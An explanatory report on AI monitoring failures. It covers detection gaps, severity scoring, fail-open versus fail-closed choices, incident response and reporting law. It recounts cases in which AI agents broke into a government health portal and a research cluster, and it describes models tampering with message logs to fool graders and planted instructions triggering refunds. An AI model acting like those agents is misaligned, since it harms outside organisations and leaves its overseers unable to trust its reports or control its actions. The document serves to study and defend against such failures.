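OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic because, for its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. Even after a page, someone would have had to stop the evaluation to prevent the breach, and on-call staff had declined to do that on 27 June.

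Outside checks on this history are limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI set the terms of their review, which covered only about a week around the breach (Fortune, 2026). The account of the May and June warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

A high coverage figure could easily have hidden the gap. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover less than 0.1 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The July evaluations were a separate activity, so they could be completely unmonitored without affecting that figure. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, use tools in training or evaluations. For its more capable Astra-class models, it requires them for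 any use with tools.

In the Medicare case, it is less clear whether a live monitor was absent, failed or raised an alert that nobody acted on. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, which doesn't settle the question. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that unintended contact with the internet triggers an alarm. This suggests that no such alarm covered the agent in June.

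The Australian government's systems also missed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the access and at least 29 more to report it. In a later case involving the state government of New South Wales, OpenAI alerted that government within 48 hours, KBC reported. One case is little evidence, but a live alarm can save weeks compared with a search of old records.

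### A severity scale

Three things determine the severity of a loss: how much traffic it affects, how bad the harm could be and which detectors still work. An operator can combine the first and third into the expected number of missed events:

M = N × s × (t / 24) × r × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of requests a day, s is the share that lost monitoring, and t is how many hours the loss lasted. The detector would have correctly flagged a share r of the affected requests, and the remaining detectors catch a share c of what it would have flagged.

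Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, and 5 percent of its traffic goes unmonitored for three hours. That is 62,500 requests. If the detector normally raises one true flag per 10,000 requests, it would have raised about 6.25 in that time. If a second detector catches 60 percent of those events, the expected number missed falls to 2.5.

These figures are averages. If harmful requests arrive independently, the number missed without a second detector would be between 2 and 11 about 96 percent of the time. Even with the second detector, there is a 92 percent chance that the company missed at least one. The formula also leaves out harm that the lost detector would have missed anyway. The real number could be much higher if attackers noticed the gap and sent more requests.

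At the start of an incident nobody knows how long it will last, so the scale should use the expected number of missed events per day. The limits below are illustrative:

| Harm from a missed event | Less than one a day | One or more a day |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to correct, such as a wrong baggage limit | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Costs money or exposes private data | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Could injure people or damage other organisations' systems | Level 2 | Level 1 |

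At level 1, an alert pages the duty staff and a manager with the authority to stop the service, and they must contain the risk within 30 minutes. At level 2, an alert pages the duty staff, who have two hours to contain it. Staff handle level 3 losses during the working day, and software records level 4 losses for a weekly review.

In the example, the company would miss 50 events a day without a second detector and 20 with one. If those events could injure people, the loss is level 1 either way. The second detector would have to catch more than 98 percent of the 50 events to lower the loss to level 2.

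Losing a detector would be less serious for Calder. If its reasoning detector stopped working on host-2, which handles about 30 percent of the traffic, Calder would miss an average of 0.3 planted instructions a day. A missed instruction could lead to a wrongful refund, which costs money, so this loss is level 3. Losing the detector on both hosts would be level 2. The confidence detector raises 400 flags a day, and if one in ten is right, losing it would let through 40 shaky statements a day. Most would be easy to correct, so that loss is also level 3.

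If staff don't yet know how much traffic a loss affects, they should assume all of it. They should count a remaining detector as working only after it has passed a test. They should raise the severity level if they suspect an attack or if the last successful test was long ago, since many events may already have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI is developing a severity scale for misbehaviour by its models. Its example triggers include attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. A working monitor might catch these events, but a complete scale would also need a trigger for the loss of the monitor.

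### Fail open, fail closed or reduced service

While a detector is down, the operator can keep serving every request, refuse the affected ones or offer a reduced service. Azure's content filter lets replies through unchecked when it fails, so customers who want to hold those replies back have to build that step themselves.

The strongest argument for failing open is that nearly all requests are harmless. In the three-hour example, refusing the 62,500 affected requests would stop about six harmful ones and turn away more than 62,000 ordinary ones. Some of the people turned away, such as a traveller stranded overnight, may need help urgently. Failing closed also lets an attacker shut down a service by breaking its detector. And if an unreliable detector keeps causing outages, engineers will be under pressure to remove it.

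The best argument for failing closed is that some harm is irreversible. No amount of good service to other customers makes up for helping someone build a weapon. If a service fails open, an attacker who can disable the detector can do what the detector was meant to catch. Failing closed also turns the silent loss of a detector into an outage, which people notice and hurry to repair.

A rough calculation can help when the harm has a price. Let H be the cost of one missed event and C the cost of refusing one ordinary request. Refusing requests is cheaper on average if

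r × (1 − c) × H > C

If one request in 10,000 produces a true flag and there is no other detector, refusing requests while the detector is down is justified only if a missed event does more than 10,000 times as much harm as a refusal. If a second detector catches 60 percent of these events, the threshold rises to 25,000 times. Both figures assume that the lost detector would have prevented the harm. A detector that reads the previous day's logs may only limit the damage, so its loss is a weaker reason to refuse requests.

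Reduced service can do better than a full shutdown or normal service because it can target the riskiest requests. Suppose a wrongful refund costs Calder $400 and refusing an ordinary request costs $1. If one of the assistant's 40,000 daily requests leads to a planted instruction that the detector should catch, shutting down the whole assistant isn't worthwhile. But suppose all of these instructions ask for refunds and only 600 requests a day use the refund tool. One in 600 of those is dangerous, so the expected loss is about 67 cents per request. If delaying a refund costs Calder 50 cents, pausing refunds is worthwhile. Customers can still look up bookings and ask about fares.

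The operator can also reduce service by delaying the output until a slower monitor or a person has checked it. This works for an email or a refund but is poorly suited to a live chat. Another option is to switch to another model or host with working detectors. That keeps every feature available, but the backup may lack capacity, and thresholds set for one model may not suit another.

Reduced service is harder to build than a single on-off switch, and each mode can fail differently. A refund tool that is supposed to turn off might stay on because nobody has used the switch for a year, so Calder should practise using it.

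An operator can also fail open for a fixed time and then switch to a safer mode. OpenAI uses a similar deadline for alerts about its models' behaviour. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a reasoning monitor detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, paged teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If these deadlines had applied to the security alert of 19 July, the pause would have come by about 13:00 instead of 17:37. Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster between those times.

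The company with 10 million requests a day could set the same limit for a lost detector. In 30 minutes, about 10,400 requests would go unmonitored, and the company could expect to miss one event. That is clearly acceptable if the event is a wrong baggage limit, but if it is help with a weapon, the safer mode should start at once.

### The response

The parser fault that removed host-2's reasoning text at 14:10 shows how a small incident might go. After the 14:30 capability report, the duty engineer confirms the loss by sending a known-positive test through each host. Only the flag from host-1 reaches the staff queue, which rules out a simple counting error. She opens a level 3 incident.

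She also needs to know when the unmonitored interval began, so she starts from the last successful test on host-2, at 13:53. According to the response logs, reasoning text kept arriving until 14:10, so she can move the start to 14:10. If the text had kept arriving but the detector had stopped recognising it, she would have had to treat everything since 13:53 as unmonitored.

At 14:40 she turns off the refund tool for conversations on host-2 to contain the risk. About 250 responses had gone unmonitored by then. She doesn't change anything else yet, because a restart could destroy evidence of the cause.

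Next she copies the affected conversations, tool-call logs and gateway settings to separate storage, since routine deletion might remove the originals. The assistant and its tools must not be able to write there. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised service on 5 July before rebuilding the service. It later found that models had sometimes tried to tamper with their own message logs to fool automated graders, although none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Calder should restrict access to its copies and set a deletion date, because they contain customers' personal data.

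The engineer then looks for harm in the stored traffic. The reasoning text is gone, so she can't run the detector on it, as she could have if the host's server had put it in the wrong field. She can still compare each refund in the tool-call log with what the customer asked for. With only 250 responses, she can finish this in an afternoon.

She could also replay the conversations on host-1 and read the new reasoning, but the model might act differently the second time. OpenAI notes that when it replayed past failures, it could not guarantee that the model would repeat the same action. A replay that goes well is therefore weak evidence that the original conversation went well.

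A larger operator has to rescan automatically. If nine out of ten flags are false, running the restored detector over 62,500 requests would produce about 63 flags for people to read. Much larger searches are possible. Information Age reported that a review of billions of training and evaluation runs found the Medicare access. According to KBC, Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches and found none. When a search will take weeks, staff should start with the sessions that could have done the most damage, such as those with access to outside systems.

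Calder should tell its host about the fault immediately. If the search finds a wrongful refund, Calder should tell the affected customer and supplier without waiting for a complete explanation. Some companies also have legal reporting duties. An early notice can turn out to be wrong, so the notice should separate what the company knows from what it suspects. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to tell people even when it had only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

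The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, Information Age reported. For a serious incident, the sender should contact a named person and keep trying until that person confirms receipt.

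Restoring the detector and restoring the service are separate decisions. Once the host has repaired the parser, Calder should test the channel while refunds remain off. Someone Calder chose in advance should then approve turning refunds back on. OpenAI plans to define who may pause an activity and who may approve restoring it, which is easier to do before an incident than during one.

Calder should count the channel as restored only when known-positive tests reach the staff queue. FirstEnergy's support staff had no equivalent step in 2003. One success isn't enough if the fault was partial. If half the tests were still failing, five in a row would pass about 3 percent of the time. Detecting a smaller remaining fault takes many more tests. If the true success rate were 95 percent, 59 tests in a row would pass about 5 percent of the time, so 59 straight successes are good evidence that the rate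 is higher.

Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of past failures with the new monitor in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts succeed in getting around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but the monitor was one of the main ways OpenAI would have learned of a successful attempt. OpenAI later adjusted the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such adjustments can make a detector miss more, so the operator should repeat the known-positive tests after each one.

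The review should record how the loss began, how long it took to find and how many requests went unmonitored. We would expect about 0.006 missed planted instructions in Calder's 250 responses, so the low severity was reasonable. The review should also check whether anyone noticed the fault earlier but had no clear way to report it, as may have happened at OpenAI in May. It should compare the detector's total downtime with what Calder assumed when it approved the assistant. If Calder expected the reasoning detector to be down 1 percent of the time and it has been down 5 percent, whoever approved the refund tool should decide again whether to keep it.

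## What laws and standards require when monitoring fails

Some security standards require operators to act when a detector stops working, even if nobody has been harmed, but AI laws mostly don't. Reporting duties in those laws usually begin only after an injury, a large financial loss or a model deceiving its developer, so a company whose safety monitor fails for a month often has no duty to tell anyone.

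### Security standards

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. Its requirement 10.7.2 reads, "*Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed promptly*" (myctrl.tools). The requirement names ten kinds of control, including network security controls, anti-malware software, audit logging and the mechanisms that review the logs. In AI monitoring, the equivalent of the log is a safety signal, and the equivalent of the review is a detector.

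According to WithPCI's *10.7.3 Failures of any critical security control systems are responded to promptly*, the company must restore the failed control, find the cause, prevent a repeat, and identify and address "any security issues that arose during the failure". It must also record when the failure began and ended, which gives the length of the unmonitored interval. These duties apply even if nobody has stolen card data, but 10.7.3 doesn't require the company to tell a regulator or the public.

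PCI DSS requirement 10.7.2 was optional good practice until 31 March 2025 and is now compulsory. WithPCI notes that assessors must verify that a failed control produces an alert. AWS rates this work as high effort and medium impact in *Timely detection and alerting of critical control failures*.

Calder takes card payments, so the standard applies to the systems that handle its customers' card data. The reasoning detector isn't among the ten controls, although the list is open-ended. If the refund tool sends only a booking number and an amount to a separate payment system, an assessor would probably treat the detector as out of scope.

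US federal agencies use a different set of rules, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, NIST, that many companies also adopt. Its control AU-5, on missing records, mainly requires an organisation to alert staff it has chosen, within a time it has set, "in the event of an audit logging process failure" (CSF Tools, *AU-5*). This applies to systems at all three of NIST's impact levels, from low to high. The organisation must also decide what else to do, but it may decide to do nothing, according to NIST's guidance as reproduced by Open Security Architecture.

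How AU-5 affects an AI system depends on what the operator counts as logging. McLennan Community College's *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* includes any failure to send events to the central logging system among logging failures. If Calder used that definition and listed reasoning text among the events it must record, the parser fault at host-2 would be a logging failure, and Calder would have to alert someone.

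Control SI-6 is closer to a known-positive test. It requires the organisation to verify that chosen security functions work correctly and to alert staff when a test fails. The organisation must then shut the system down, restart it or take another action it has specified, according to myctrl.tools' *SI-6 Security And Privacy Function Verification*. However, NIST includes SI-6 only in its baseline for high-impact systems.

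NIST leaves the test frequency to the organisation. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, requires a test at least monthly, as Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification* shows. That would be far too rare for a detection channel like Calder's, which fails about once per 1,000 hours. With 730 hours between tests, λτ is 0.73, and the exact proof-test formula gives

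1 − (1 − e^(−0.73)) / 0.73 ≈ 0.29

The operator could meet the monthly minimum even though the channel would spend 29 percent of its time failed without anyone noticing. An operator could also leave its AI detectors off the list of functions to test. Both NIST controls can therefore require action when a detector fails, but only if the operator has chosen to include that detector.

### Incidents under US state law

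California's SB 53, the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Calder only uses a model, so the law places no duties on it.

Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds:

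- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one event involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

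Only the last kind can occur without harm, and it doesn't cover accidents. If a software update or a careless employee disabled a developer's reasoning monitor for a month, the developer would have nothing to report, because no model had deceived it.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but may struggle to discover that a model has disabled the monitor. The evidence of deception might be in reasoning text that nobody was reading, so losing the monitor can delay the start of the 15 days indefinitely.

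The definition is hard to apply. For example, OpenAI discovered that models had tried to tamper with their own message logs. The attempts look like deception, but those OpenAI observed had no effect on its monitoring, so lawyers could disagree about whether they demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York came close to adopting a broader rule. In 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which defined "safety incident" to include "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The failure also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. An earlier print of the bill, in New York State Senate records, defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A week-long outage of a developer's classifier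 for bioweapon requests could well have met that test, though a ten-minute outage probably would not have.

New York's final law dropped the category. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite much of it to match California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still* (2025). In negotiations, legislators won back a 72-hour reporting deadline in place of California's 15 days and kept the duty to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. But the definition in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists the same four kinds of incident as California's.

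New York's reasonable-belief rule still helps when a developer finds its monitor switched off and sees signs that a model did it. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, the 72 hours would start once the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, the developer could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident.

Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. A version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on the Illinois General Assembly's website repeats the four kinds of incident almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the enacted definitions closely match those of California and New York.

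A federal bill would cover more incidents than state laws do. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July draft from Rep. Trahan's office, counts unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is killed or injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four triggers require no harm. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might well count as a loss of control under the bill's wording. Under California's law, it would count only if it had injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or met the deception test. Neither the bill nor California's law would make an accidental monitoring failure itself reportable, even if it let such a breach go unnoticed.

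### Developers' own commitments

The state laws can apply to a failed detector indirectly, because they make some of a developer's promises legally binding. California requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. If a developer promises in its framework that a classifier will check every request for help with biological weapons, running the model without that classifier may break the law even if nobody makes such a request.

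How much the duty requires depends on what the company has promised. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring as one of many sources for its risk assessments, so a broken monitor wouldn't obviously breach it. A newer OpenAI rule allows its more capable models to use tools in training and evaluations only while reasoning monitors are running. That rule is specific enough for an outsider to check, and it would have much more legal force as part of the framework than as an internal policy.

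OpenAI's response times have a gap similar to the one in California's deadline. The company's 30-minute target for notifying staff starts only when a reasoning monitor detects something, so it never starts if the monitor is down. A commitment about monitoring failures needs its own deadline, which could run from the last successful known-positive test.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer can be penalized for failing to report an incident or to follow its own framework. This gives its lawyers a reason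 to keep the monitoring section vague, because the developer is less likely to violate a framework that promises less.

Permanent changes are easier to catch because a large developer in California or New York that makes a material change to its framework, such as removing a detector, must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Illinois also requires independent audits. In the version of the law on the legislature's website, these start in 2028, and the auditor must describe any material deviations from the law's framework and transparency requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. An audit might reveal a detector that had been broken for months, but because audits are yearly, it could come long after the failure.

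A large developer must also not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. A developer that knew its monitor was down but kept advertising full coverage could violate this rule. If it didn't know, it might be protected, because the rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. If courts were generous about what is reasonable, a company that rarely tested its detectors would have a better defence than one that tested them every five minutes, because it would be less likely to know about a failure.

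### European rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to covering a broken detector, but mainly for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Calder's travel assistant would probably not be one. Once the rules for these systems apply, Article 12 will require them to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. If that recording breaks, the system may no longer conform to the Act. Article 20 requires the provider, the company that put the system on the market, to take corrective action as soon as it has reason to think the system doesn't conform, even if no one has been hurt.

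Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, will have a similar duty under Article 26. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer that lost its only check for discriminatory rejections might have such a reason. The Act doesn't mention detectors, though, so the employer would have to judge how much losing the check had increased the risk.

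Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, so a provider that lost this data would have to restore it to keep complying. Article 73's duty to report serious incidents is narrower. Providers must report a malfunction only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

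Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to them. Signatories agree to report serious incidents and to update a model's safety report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. If that case depended on a classifier, a long failure of the classifier could require an update even if it caused no harm, though a ten-minute failure almost certainly wouldn't.

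The table compares the reporting duties. The three state laws also require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Law | Can an incident occur without harm? | Does an accidentally broken detector count? | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | 15 days after discovery |
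| New York, as first passed | Yes, including a critical failure of controls | Yes, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours after learning of it or reasonably believing it occurred |
| New York, as amended | As in California | No | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that it occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | No | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred |
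| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only as a breach of fundamental rights law | Only if it leads to one of the listed outcomes | 15 days at most, sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure |

### Should developers have to report a lost detector?

Rules that require a report only after harm occurs depend on someone noticing the harm, which is less likely when the monitor is broken. Requiring companies to report the loss of monitoring itself would avoid this problem. It would also let regulators spot faults that several companies share. If the same update to an open-source inference server disabled monitors at five developers, each might regard its own failure as minor, but a regulator that received all five reports could warn everyone else who used the software.

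An attacker would benefit from knowing which monitors were down, but confidential reporting would reduce that risk. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals. A developer could also send the details after restoring the detector.

The number of reports would be a bigger problem. The company with 50 detection channels has about 438 genuine losses a year, so ten such companies would send regulators about 12 reports a day. Nearly all would be about short faults that did no damage, and regulators could miss the important ones.

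A minimum duration would remove most of these. Suppose the company tests its channels every five minutes and its repair times average four hours and follow an exponential distribution, in which long repairs become steadily rarer. The share of losses that last more than t hours is then about e^(−t/4):

| Report only losses longer than | Share of losses | Reports a year from one company |
|---|---|---|
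| No minimum | 100% | 438 |
| 4 hours | 37% | 161 |
| 12 hours | 5% | 22 |
| 24 hours | 0.25% | 1 |

The rule should measure the duration of a loss from the last successful test, which would reward frequent testing. Otherwise a company could make its losses look short by testing rarely. Under this rule, a company that tested only once a week would have to report most losses, because it often couldn't show that they had lasted less than 24 hours.

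The same duration limit doesn't work for every detector. An hour without a detector for requests for help with weapons could matter more than a month without one for wrong baggage limits. Regulators could set a shorter limit for detectors that a developer relied on when deciding to release a model, but the developer would have to name those detectors in advance, and it might name as few as possible.

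The rule could also penalise companies for monitoring more. A developer with 50 detectors would have far more failures to report than one with two, and a developer with none would have nothing to report. The rule would not have covered OpenAI's July evaluations, because they had no reasoning monitors. To cover that case, regulators would have to require monitors for certain activities and treat any long period without one as reportable, whatever the cause.

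That would be a much larger step than adding a fifth kind of incident to the state laws. A rule modelled on PCI DSS would be easier to introduce. It would require developers to notice when any detector named in their framework fails, record how long the failure lasted and search for harm that occurred during that time. They would report only the long failures to the state and keep records of the others for auditors. Companies that handle payment cards already do most of this for their firewalls and logs.
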